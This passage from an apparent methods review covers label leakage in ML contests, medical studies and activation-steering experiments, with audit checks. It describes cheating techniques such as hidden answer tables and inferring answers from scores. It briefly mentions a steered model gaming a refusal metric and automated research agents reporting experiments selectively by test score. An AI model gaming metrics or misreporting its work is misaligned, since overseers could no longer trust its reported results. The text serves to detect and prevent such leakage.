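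The IJCNN 2011 contest gave 119 teams a map of links between users of a social network. The test consisted of 8,960 further links, half of them real and half invented. The organisers had replaced the users' names with random numbers, but it emerged on the contest forum that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The winners, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, explain how they downloaded a large part of Flickr's network themselves and matched it to the contest data:

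1. They compared the most popular users in both networks by how far their followers overlapped, and matched ten of them by eye.
2. A program extended the match to other users by comparing their links to users it had already matched.
3. For each test link between two matched users, they checked whether the link existed on Flickr.

This covered 57.0% of the test links, with 98.7% accuracy. When users had several possible matches and none of the possible pairs had a link on Flickr, the team predicted that the test link was invented. This covered another 18.7%, with 98.1% accuracy. For the rest, an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.881.

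The winners' complete entry scored 0.981, ahead of a runner-up that scored 0.969 without looking anything up. The winners needed the lookup to come first, because their classifier alone would have scored only 0.953 on the whole test set, even though they had trained it partly on recovered test answers.

Narayanan and colleagues told the organisers about their method while they were leading and offered to withdraw, but the organisers accepted it. In their paper, they warn that the training route described earlier is harder to detect. A contestant looks up the test answers, trains an ordinary model on them and submits only the model. Organisers who rerun the training code could catch a program that looks up answers, but they could miss a good deal of fitting to the test set because a complex model has so many settings.

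### Answers stored in the winning program

The closest parallel to a steering vector that contains the correct answers comes from a Kaggle contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site. Contestants had to predict from a pet's listing how quickly someone would adopt it. The winning team, BestPetting, scored 0.912 out of 1 and received $10,000.

According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team obtained the test answers, probably by collecting them from the PetFinder.my or Kaggle websites, and stored them in its program in encoded form. Functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict" and "process" decoded the answers and substituted them for some of the predictions. Benjamin Minixhofer, who finished sixth, found the code nine months after the contest while helping PetFinder.my put the winning entries to use. He calculated that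 without the stored answers, the program would have scored 0.4275 and finished about 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one member.

The published details are not quite consistent. Vice reports that the program used a stored answer for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect result. If the score were an average over pets, correcting one prediction in ten could add at most 0.1, not 0.48. A score that penalised large errors more heavily could rise more, but hardly by that much. Either the program replaced more than one prediction in ten, or the two scores are not directly comparable. Using only some of the answers still makes a leak harder to notice from the score.

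The equivalent in steering is item-level leakage, in which the experimenter saves a file of vectors for all the test questions and loads the matching one during the test. The file looks like a list of meaningless numbers, much as BestPetting's encoded answers did, and the code that loads it looks harmless. The main difference is that a steering researcher can do this by mistake. Testing on newly listed pets or newly written questions would expose the leakage in either case, because nothing has been stored for them.

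### Answers inferred from scores

A contestant can also infer test answers from scores, because every score reveals something about the answer key. Whitehill (2017) showed how much a precise score can reveal in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*. Log-loss is the average of −ln p over all test items, where p is the probability the contestant gave to the correct class. A lower loss is better, and a perfect entry scores 0.

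In Whitehill's small example, a test has two items and three possible classes. The contestant submits probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder (0.135, 0.368 and 0.497) for the first item, and e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder (0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981) for the second. If the first item belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2, the loss is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Working out the loss for every possible answer key gives nine different values:

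| | Second item is class 1 | Second item is class 2 | Second item is class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item is class 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item is class 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is class 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A reported loss of 3.00 therefore reveals both answers, although the contestant has never looked at the items.

For a larger test, Whitehill's method recovers the answers in batches. The contestant gives each item in later batches equal probabilities for all classes. If there are three classes, each of these items adds ln 3 to the total loss, whatever its true class. Items from earlier batches get their recovered answers and add almost nothing. Subtracting these known amounts leaves the loss for the current batch, which a computer can compare with the loss that each possible set of answers would produce. A batch of six has 3⁶ = 729 possible sets.

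Batch size is limited because scores have finite precision and contests usually set a minimum probability. Whitehill found probabilities that kept all possible losses at least 0.0015 apart for six items, but with seven the smallest gap never exceeded 0.0001. Six answers with three options each amount to 9.5 bits, so a single submission can reveal more than the 6.6 bits in a choice among 100 steering settings.

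Whitehill used the method in the first stage of a cervical cancer screening contest on Kaggle. The entry reached a loss of 0.00000 and placed fourth out of 848 without any classifier. The first stage was mostly for information, so the result did not decide the contest. Whitehill recommends judging contestants only on items for which they have never received a score.

Accuracy scores reveal less about the labels than log-loss scores do, but a contestant can still exploit them. Whitehill credits Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt with an attack that resembles the earlier example of a vote among random answer sheets. The contestant submits many random sheets, keeps those that score above 50% on the public leaderboard, and takes their majority answer for each item. With 1,000 sheets and 4,000 two-option public items, the majority answer is correct on about 61% of the public items. It is correct on only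 50% of the private items, because the kept sheets are still random there.

Blum and Hardt also proposed a defence, the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the same team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A contestant who submits random answers then learns nothing new from most submissions, and so cannot tell which ones to keep.

Both attacks are extreme forms of selection leakage. An experimenter who repeatedly adjusts a steering vector and keeps the changes that raise the test score is also extracting answers from scores, without opening the answer file. Some steering studies report the average log-probability of the correct answer, which is finer-grained than accuracy and so reveals more about the answers.

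### Why reusing a test set often does little harm

Ordinary contestants also see their public scores and adapt to them, but this seems to inflate results much less than the attacks suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. If contestants had fitted their models to the public items, public scores would have risen more than private scores.

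They found little sign of this. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores followed each other closely. Among the top tenth of submissions, the two scores differed by more than chance would explain in some contests, but typically by less than one percentage point. The exceptions had unusual data: one contest had not divided its public and private items at random, another took about 4,000 test items from only seven people, and a third had only 90 public items.

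The selection bound derived earlier assumes that nobody adapts to earlier scores. It is 0.9 points for one of the larger contests, which had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items. With 1,000 submissions and 90 public items, it is 20 points. Steering studies that choose settings on 50 or 81 questions are closer to the second case, so the meta-analysis provides limited reassurance about their results.

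A direct leak is more harmful because it supplies the answers. Choosing the best of 24,532 submissions uses at most 14.6 bits of information about the 59,657 public answers, whereas a table storing a tenth of those answers would contain nearly 6,000. Many submissions are also alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

A direct leak can also cover the private items, raising the private score along with the public one. The patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008 and the Flickr lookup both worked on the whole test set. Comparing public and private scores would not reveal either leak, so Roelofs and colleagues' finding is not evidence that direct leaks are rare.

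The individual cases prove that each mechanism occurs, but they cannot show how common direct leaks are either, because the record includes only leaks that someone noticed and published. Rosset and colleagues, who found two leaks in 2008 and used both to win, doubted that they had found every leak in those contests.

### Contests and fixed benchmarks

Despite this record, Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions guard against leakage better than fixed public benchmarks do. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network, because its questions may then enter training data. A contest can test thousands of entries at once, before the questions spread, and can run them on a server without internet access. Many teams are also looking for any leaks that occur.

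Nearly all of the paper's authors work at Kaggle, and the PetFinder case shows that a leak can escape thousands of eyes for months. The paper also discusses objections, including the view that performance in real use is the only test that still matters. Its best evidence is a set of contest designs that do not depend on anyone noticing a leak:

- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them.
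- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize freezes each entry for three months and then tests it on software problems that people reported in the meantime.

A steering study could do the same by fixing the vector, layer and strength before anyone writes the test questions. This would rule out stored answers, lookups and repeated use of test scores, but not clues like the patient numbers, because new questions produced the same way as the old ones can carry the same clue.

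## Leakage in clinical and biomedical prediction

Competitions show how leaks work, but medical research gives a better idea of how often they occur and how much they matter. Reviewers have checked groups of published studies for leakage, and several teams have reanalysed the data behind particular results. Most of this work concerns ordinary prediction tasks, such as predicting which patients will die in hospital. But one study, of microbes in tumours, closely resembles an intervention built from correct answers, because a processing step changed the data in ways that revealed each tumour's type.

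### Diagnoses recorded after the outcome

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. Staff can revise the codes during a patient's stay and finalise them only after discharge. A model that uses the final codes to predict death during the same stay therefore has information that no doctor would have when the prediction is needed. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with abdominal pain, develops septic shock from appendicitis and dies after a cardiac arrest. Early in the stay, the only diagnosis is abdominal pain, but the final codes include the cardiac arrest.

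One review examined how often studies make the error of predicting an event during a hospital stay from that stay's diagnostic codes. It covered the 50 prediction studies with the most citations per year for each of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of hospital records. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that stay's diagnostic codes as inputs. The documentation for both databases warns against doing so.

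The 40.2% figure applies to well-cited studies of these two databases. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which are harder for outsiders to check, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

Ramadan and colleagues also tested how well the codes alone predict death, using 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. They split the data by admission date, trained on the earliest 70%, and removed patients from the validation and test sets if they also appeared in the training set. Three common types of model reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976 on the test set. They report that this beats published models that used many other kinds of information about the same patients.

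This is because the most influential codes describe the death itself, or decisions that staff made when they expected it. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, "brain death" by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on a code for "do not resuscitate" status.

Other codes can leak information less obviously. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important in one model, perhaps because staff record minor problems only when a patient is fairly stable. A modeller who deleted every code related to dying would probably have kept this one.

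Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 published studies, so their experiment does not measure how much leakage raised those studies' scores. They also did not compare their model with one limited to diagnoses that doctors knew on admission, such as diabetes or a broken leg. Those diagnoses alone would account for some of the 0.976 score. Splitting the data carefully could not prevent the leak, because the leaked information was in the test patients' own records.

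### Treatment that reveals the diagnosis

Treatment can reveal a diagnosis in the same way. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use prediction models to catch it early. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that if a record shows a patient has started antibiotics, a model can predict sepsis by detecting that a doctor already suspects it. Even without antibiotics in the record, a fever and a fast heartbeat may make sepsis obvious before anyone records the diagnosis, and a prediction at that point has little value.

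The way researchers select the data can also leak the label. Suppose they use each sepsis patient's record from admission until sepsis begins, but the whole hospital stay for everyone else. Only the records of patients without sepsis will include events that typically happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, so the model can learn that these events mean "no sepsis".

A single score for the whole hospital stay does not distinguish early warnings from late ones. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, but 50 of those 80 are already on antibiotics when it does. The model has detected 80% of the cases, but warned doctors in time to change the treatment in at most 30%. Reporting separate scores for predictions made before and after treatment began would show this difference.

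Measured performance also depends on how the label is defined. A sepsis model from the hospital software company Epic performed worse in an outside evaluation, and Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the evaluation's more careful definition of sepsis. A drop in performance at a new hospital therefore does not by itself prove that the original result came from leakage.

### A normalisation step that marked the cancer type

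*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020) reported that different cancers contain different mixtures of microbes. It used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from 33 types of cancer. The researchers removed *reads* (short fragments of sequenced genetic material) that matched the human genome, compared the rest with microbial genomes, and counted the matches to 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples. Most of the classifiers trained on these counts identified cancer types with 95–100% accuracy.

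*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports two serious errors in an earlier study. The first was that the study counted millions of human reads as microbial. In bladder cancer samples, for example, it counted an average of 560,000 reads of the bacterium *Streptococcus*, while the re-analysis found 36. This error alone would not necessarily reveal which cancer a sample came from.

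The second error did reveal the label. Sequencing centres use different equipment and methods, so the original researchers *normalised* the counts to make them comparable. Their procedure, Voom-SNM, first takes logarithms, which turns zeros into other numbers, and then estimates and removes the effects of technical differences.

*Hepandensovirus*, which infects crustaceans, shows what went wrong. One of the 17,625 samples had two reads of this virus and all the others had none, so the raw counts were useless for telling cancers apart. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had that value or a lower one. A rule that selected all samples at or below this value would therefore find 90% of the adrenal tumours and wrongly include 77 other samples. (The paper prints the rule with a "greater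 than" sign, but its counts fit only this version.)

*Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) reports that the adrenal cancer classifier gave this virus almost ten times as much weight as any other genus. The original researchers had responded to an earlier version of this criticism by saying that a difference of 0.006 between normalised values was not significant. But a classifier can put a threshold between two values however close they are, just as contestants could separate radio signals by a tiny difference in numerical precision.

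To test whether normalisation alone could produce accurate classifiers, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values from the original study and ran its code on 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. For the typical cancer type, the classifier detected 94% of the tumours and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, it did at least as well as the original classifier. Because the raw counts were all zero, normalisation must have added the information that distinguished the cancer types.

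### How the cancer type entered the data

In their reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) state that the normalisation never had access to the cancer type. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the procedure went wrong.

The label most likely leaks through the sequencing centre. Suppose the procedure subtracts 0.02 from every value at one centre because its counts tend to be too high. A count of zero needs no correction, but it now becomes 0.02 lower at that centre than elsewhere. If the centre handled only certain cancers, this difference helps to identify them. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, report that all the adrenocortical samples came from the University of North Carolina.

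This cannot be the whole explanation, because that centre was also the only source for nine other cancer types, as Zhu and colleagues note. Correcting for the centre alone would have marked all ten types in the same way, but only 77 other samples had the low *Hepandensovirus* value. Something else must have separated the adrenal tumours from the other nine types, possibly the procedure's corrections for other technical variables.

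Labels could leak more directly into classifiers that distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Supervised normalisation lets the user specify a biological difference to preserve while removing technical ones. *PTTM*, another study of tumour microbes that used Voom-SNM, specified the difference between tumour and normal tissue. If the 2020 study did the same, its normalisation used the label that these classifiers had to predict. That would help explain another of Gihawi and colleagues' examples. All 906 head and neck samples had zero reads of the virus *Mulikevirus*, but after normalisation nearly all the tumours had higher values than the normal tissue.

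A steering experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an experimenter stores activations for correct and incorrect answers in two files and subtracts each file's average from its contents. If one entry averages 5.1 in the first file and 4.9 in the second, a value of 5 in that entry becomes −0.1 in the first and +0.1 in the second, so identical activations now differ by label. Splitting the questions into training and test sets afterwards would not help, because the experimenter has already used the test labels to choose what to subtract. Running identical activations through the whole procedure would expose the problem, as the all-zero test did for the tumours.

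### The reply and the retraction

Sepich-Poore and colleagues defended the original conclusion by testing samples from one sequencing centre at a time. In seven centres, classifiers trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalised counts, and the two relied on similar genera. Scrambling the cancer labels lowered the performance of both. The team argued that if normalisation had created the differences between cancers, the classifiers trained on raw counts should have done worse.

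This shows that the raw data also contained information about cancer type. It does not refute the result of the all-zero test, which pooled the centres as the original study had, because testing one centre at a time removes the differences between centres that normalisation may have turned into clues. The raw counts also included human reads, so a classifier might have detected differences in human genetic material instead of microbes.

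Sepich-Poore and colleagues dispute that last point. They found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their original databases. They also report that cancers still differed after they cleaned the data more thoroughly, including with Gihawi and colleagues' procedure. Some links between microbes and cancer are certainly real. Zhu and colleagues note that human papillomavirus is still the most abundant microbe in cervical cancer samples under stricter methods.

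*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024, four months after the reply appeared. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert reviewers examined the criticisms and the reply, and confirmed that some findings were affected and that the data no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. All the original authors agreed to the retraction. The notice does not specify which of the two errors was decisive, so it does not establish how much of the accuracy came from normalisation.

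By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen had reused its data. One of these papers claimed to predict patients' survival and drug response. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew it in *Retraction Note* after they reanalysed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce the results. A published file of steering vectors or activations could spread a leak in the same way, since later users may never see how its makers used the labels.

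### Labels calculated from the inputs

In some datasets, the label is a summary of the inputs. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, examined two public datasets that researchers have used to train autism screening models, often with reported accuracies above 95%. Each dataset contains the answers to a ten-item questionnaire, the total score, a few personal details and a label for autistic traits. The label is based on the total score rather than a doctor's diagnosis. Among the 1,054 toddlers, it is "yes" for all 728 who scored above 3 and "no" for the other 326, so a model can predict it by adding up the answers and checking whether the total is above 3.

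The second dataset covers 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults. Nobody with a score below 6 has the label "yes", but only 1,804 of the 2,880 people with a score of 6 or more have it. Ben Ammar and Karamti combined the two datasets and removed the leaking information in stages.

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score, ten answers and personal details | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and personal details | 0.946 |
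| Personal details only | 0.766 |
| Personal details only, toddlers | 0.615 |
| Personal details only, older group | 0.733 |
| Personal details without age, both groups | 0.536 |

The perfect result in the first row is hard to reconcile with the 1,076 people who scored at least 6 but have the label "no". Most likely, the true cut-off is 7 and all of them scored exactly 6. The second row is also puzzling, because a model should be able to add up ten answers almost perfectly. Perhaps the recorded answers do not always match the recorded scores.

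Even the 0.766 overstates how well personal details predict an individual's label. The label is "yes" for 69% of the toddlers but only 30% of the older group, so a model can improve its predictions by using age to identify which dataset a person came from. The dataset alone gives an AUROC of 0.61. The patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008 similarly revealed the source of each record. The separate results for toddlers and the older group avoid this problem.

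The questionnaire answers would be available in real use, so they do not count as label leakage under the working test given earlier. They are illegitimate inputs only if the model is supposed to detect autism. If it is supposed to reproduce the questionnaire's result, the model is valid but pointless. Even with the answers removed, the label is still a questionnaire result and not a diagnosis, so even the last row measures how well a model predicts a questionnaire result.

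A steering study can have the same weakness if a fixed rule both creates the labels and scores the output. Suppose an experimenter labels every text containing "I cannot" as a refusal, builds a vector from those labels, and counts the same phrase in the steered model's output. The steered model could get a perfect score by writing "I cannot" and then answering every harmful request in full. People reading the outputs would notice this, but using separate questions for training and testing would not reveal it.

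### The number of affected papers

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews of leakage from many fields. It lists 294 affected papers in 17 fields, while the preprint listed 329 in the same number of fields. The survey's latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. The growth since 2023 partly reflects a wider search, and a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648.

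The total does not show what share of all research has leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported problems, and those reviews used different standards. One found errors in 156 of 171 legal papers and another in 11 of 58 software engineering papers. They regard the total as a lower bound, because most reviewers read only the papers and could not see errors in the code. Correcting the errors may also lower an affected paper's score substantially or hardly change it.

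To measure the effect in one field, they reanalysed research that predicts civil wars from data such as national income and type of government. Of the 124 papers they found, 12 focused on predicting civil wars, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

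In three of the four papers, the problem involved *imputation*, filling in missing values by estimating them from the rest of the data. One team imputed the training and test data together, and two others incorrectly reused a dataset that already contained imputed values. If the data used for imputation include the test outcomes, the filled-in values can carry information about those outcomes. The fourth paper used inputs that were close substitutes for the outcome, civil war.

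After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models lost their advantage in three papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC (the same measure as AUROC) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had also affected logistic regression, but the complex models gained more from them. Comparing a model with a simple baseline that uses the same data therefore does not correct for leakage. The same applies to a steering study that compares a trained intervention with a plain average.

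Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One of them reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. Even with every leak corrected, this result would have been too imprecise to rank the models.

### Which types of leakage apply to steering

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types. Most have a direct counterpart in steering:

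| Type of leakage | Counterpart in steering |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Building a vector and scoring it on the same questions |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | Adjusting activations with averages that depend on the test labels |
| Selecting features on training and test data together | Choosing attention heads or layers by their test scores |
| Duplicates in training and test data | Repeated questions, or different texts with identical activations |
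| Illegitimate inputs | Using the answer key to decide when or in which direction to steer |
| Training on data from after the test period | Usually none for fixed quiz questions |
| Related training and test items | Questions written from the same template |
| An unrepresentative test set | Testing only on questions with the same correct answer |

The last type counts as leakage in their scheme, but it is not label leakage as defined here. For example, one autism prediction study they describe left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. This made the test easier without giving the model any answers. Similarly, the steering vector that turned every answer into "contradiction" scored 100% on a test containing only contradictions.

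Timing matters much less in steering than in medicine. A patient's record grows throughout a hospital stay, and a field that holds a first impression early on may later hold the cause of death, whereas the answer to a quiz question stays the same. In most steering studies, the model's activations at each token also depend only on that token and earlier ones, so activations recorded at the end of a question cannot be affected by an answer that comes later in the text.

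Timing matters again when the questions concern future events, or when a method uses later parts of a conversation to steer an earlier reply. The information is real but arrives too late to use, as when a sepsis alarm sounds after treatment has begun.

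## Auditing and reporting steering results

Labels can enter a steering experiment at so many points that no single check finds every leak. An audit therefore combines several checks, and their order matters because some work only before anyone has seen the test scores. A researcher can start by recording every use of labels, separating the questions used to build the intervention from those used to test it, and fixing the settings. A run with scrambled answers then tests whether answers still leak, and later checks help explain any gain in the real result.

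### Before the test

A record of label use needs one line for each step that reads labels, listing the step, the questions and the purpose. If the record shows that an experimenter used the Mercury question's label both to build the vector and to grade the output, that label has leaked. The easiest way to keep this record is to store the labels in a separate file and have the code write a line whenever it reads a label. This takes little work at the start of a project, but reconstructing the record later may be impossible. Readers of the ITI paper still cannot be certain whether the 81 questions used to choose settings also counted towards the final score.

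The answer key can affect the score only if a person or program reads a label, so a complete record of label reads would show every way this happened. In practice, records miss labels that someone used before the record began. For example, a published steering vector may have been built from the test questions, or an earlier study may have used those questions to choose the layer it recommends.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, provide some evidence that logs and code help in detecting faults. They studied two AI systems that carry out research and write papers on their own, and used a language model to check the work for four kinds of fault, including data leakage and selective reporting. The model's yes-or-no judgements were right 51% of the time when it was given only the finished paper, and 74% when it was also given the logs and code. Neither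 research system trained on the test data, but both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, which is hard to detect from a paper alone.

The next step is to divide the questions into training, validation and test sets. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise splitting the data by whatever will be new in real use. They point out that 600 brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the aim is to predict for new people. The same is true of 600 quiz questions from 30 templates if the claim concerns new templates. If a model tends to get all the questions from a template right or all of them wrong, the standard deviation of its accuracy can be 9 percentage points instead of 2. Repeating cross-validation with other random splits does not solve this, because the scores can agree closely and still all be too high.

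Researchers should search for duplicates before splitting the data, so that copies go into the same set. Checking every pair among 817 questions takes 333,336 comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The search should cover activations as well as text, since Zolfaghari found that different texts can produce identical activations.

Near-copies are harder to identify because the search depends on a chosen threshold. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper about software for finding leakage, compared gene measurements from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples and counted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995. Even when the split kept each of the 14 studies whole, 21,435 such pairs had one sample in training and the other in the test set. Many of these pairs may be similar tumours rather than copies, and a different threshold would give a different count. A search can also miss rewordings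 that share few words, such as the two versions of the Mercury question.

To prevent selection leakage, the researcher fixes the layer, strength, sign and scoring rule before opening the test results. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) stored a digital fingerprint of each vector before looking at any test output, so that any later change would be detectable. Fingerprinting cannot undo choices that researchers made after seeing earlier scores on the same benchmark.

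Fixing the settings this way also uses up labels, because the choice requires separate validation questions. *Nested cross-validation* avoids this by repeating the choice of settings inside each training fold, but it takes more computing. For Kₒ outer folds, Kᵢ inner folds and m settings, Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits as

Kₒ(Kᵢm + 1).

With five folds at each level and 192 combinations of layer and strength, nested cross-validation takes 4,805 fits if each combination is fitted separately, compared with 193 for a single split. Steering needs fewer fits because the same vector can be used at every strength, but the researcher still has to score every combination.

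### The scrambled-answer test

Before the real test, the researcher can run the whole procedure on scrambled answers:

1. Shuffle the correct letters among all the questions, so that each question gets the letter of a randomly chosen one.
2. Set aside every vector, probe and setting that came from the real letters, and rerun the whole procedure with the shuffled letters, including the choice of settings.
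3. Score the output against the shuffled letters.

The shuffled letters are unrelated to the questions, so nobody can predict them from the questions. Without leakage, the average score falls to or below the *majority-class rate*, which is the score for always giving the most common answer. The check doesn't use up the real test set, because a score against shuffled letters gives no information about the real score.

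Suppose a benchmark has 200 two-choice questions, with A correct for 100 and B for the other 100, and cross-validation scores each question once. Even a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly will average 50% against the shuffled letters. The number of matches has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1, or 3.5 percentage points, so about 95% of leak-free runs score between 43% and 57%.

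The next table gives expected scores for several leaks, using the assumptions from the earlier derivations. In the last row, the model's answers differ from the shuffled letters on 100 questions, and steering each question with its own vector changes 40 of those answers.

| Procedure | Expected score against shuffled letters |
|---|---|
| No leakage | 50% |
| One shared vector built from all 200 questions | 50.5% |
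| The same vector, rescaled to the length of a single difference | 57% |
| Best of 100 similar settings, chosen on the test questions | 55% |
| Best of 100 independent settings, chosen on the test questions | 59% |
| A separate vector for each question, built from its own letter | 70% |

A single run would clearly reveal the leak in the last row, but a score of 55% could easily be chance. Repeating the test with new shuffles narrows the margin. For the average of R runs on n questions, it is

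±1.96√(0.25/(nR)),

or 1.5 points for 20 runs on 200 questions. Detecting the half-point leak in the second row would take about 200 runs, but few claims depend on half a point.

The comparison has to account for how often each letter is correct. If A is correct for 140 of the 200 questions, a procedure that always answers A scores 70% without any leak. Each fold should also contain the same share of each letter. Otherwise, a shuffle that puts more As in the training folds leaves fewer in the test fold. In the balanced example with five folds, a leak-free procedure that always gave the more common training letter would average about 44%, which could hide a small leak.

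Other versions of the test can mislead in a steering study. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends shuffling the training labels, retraining the model and checking that its performance approaches the random baseline. This check suits a model that learns everything from those labels. A language model can already answer many of the questions correctly, so its score against the real letters would stay high however the experimenter built the vector.

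A faster version keeps the model's original predictions and compares them with shuffled labels. It tests whether the predictions match the real labels better than chance. A significant result doesn't indicate a leak, because a good model's predictions should also pass this test. In Korkmaz's simulations, it gave a significant result for 84% of leak-free datasets that contained a real signal.

### Leaks that scrambling cannot reveal

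Scrambling the answer letters can reveal only leakage that comes from those letters. It cannot reveal answers the model memorised in pretraining, because shuffling the letters does not change what the model memorised. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) tests for memorisation by putting a question's options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and checking whether the model gives one order an unusual probability. This can suggest that the model has seen the question, but it does not show how much that raised the model's score.

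Shuffling the answer letters also misses leakage from worked solutions, whose text still contains the real answers, and from any vector or setting that the researcher reused from an earlier study without recomputing it. Shuffling also breaks any link between an answer's label and who wrote the answer, so the test would miss that clue.

Shuffling can also hide duplicates, because two copies of a question may get different letters. Known copies should get the same answer, but the test cannot account for copies nobody has found. The faster test in Korkmaz's simulations had a similar limitation. When the data contained no real signal, it detected three kinds of leak in every dataset of 250 or more records. It flagged a fourth kind, which used future measurements, about as often as clean data, because those measurements were informative only when there was a real signal.

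A related test changes only some of the labels. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels in a two-class task, so a method without access to the flipped labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. A leak can go unnoticed if the method's score is well below that limit, but scoring the flipped questions separately makes the test more sensitive. If a researcher flips 40 of 200 answers, a leak-free method with a real accuracy of 80% should agree with about eight of the 40 flipped labels, so agreement with 20 would be strong evidence of a leak.

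### Running and scoring the real test

The safest way to keep the answers out of the output is to use two separate programs. The first, which has no access to the answer file, steers the model and saves one finished response per question. The second opens the file and grades the saved responses. This prevents the experimenter from using the test answers to choose the sign of the steering vector or which questions to steer. It also prevents the leaks seen in model editing, where the test supplied the correct words or the correct length. It does not prevent leakage from a steering vector that already contains the answers.

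Free-form responses are slower to produce than single letters, and someone has to grade them. In *SteerCheck*, three people independently rated 1,368 responses to check an automatic judge. The judge's agreement with them was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the study's minimum of 0.80. Anyone who relies on a language-model judge should therefore publish a comparison with human ratings and state whether the judge was trained on the same benchmark.

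For multiple-choice tests, the next check is to rename the options without changing the vector. This doubles the number of scoring runs for two options and multiplies it by six for three. The check detects a vector that favours a letter, but not one that contains leaked answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* found that an ITI-style method also followed the original letters more than the meanings in three models, so the problem is not specific to simple mean differences.

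Researchers should also test steering on tasks the model already does well, using the same vector and strength as in the main result. These tasks have to use the same answer words as the main task. For example, general-knowledge questions would not reveal a vector that pushes towards "contradiction", because "contradiction" is never an answer to them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* classifies an intervention as a general repair of reasoning if accuracy stays at 95% or above, but that conclusion is too strong because a vector that does nothing would also pass.

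Luo, Liang and Xuan made a similar comparison with 64 facts, pairing each fact once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for the correct fact when the user was wrong, so a test with only mistaken users would have made steering look successful every time. But in three of the four, steering lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector may simply have made the model disagree more.

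Finally, the researcher compares steering with other methods that use the same labels, especially prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting beat every steering method at bringing a concept into a model's answers, with fine-tuning second. For multiple-choice tests, a plain logit bias is another useful comparison. It needs only one number, which the researcher can choose on validation questions. If the bias corrects the same wrong answers as the vector and spoils the same right ones, there is little reason to think the vector improved the model's reasoning.

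As in the civil-war studies, comparison with a baseline does not correct for leakage that affects both methods.

### SteerCheck and the choice of control vector

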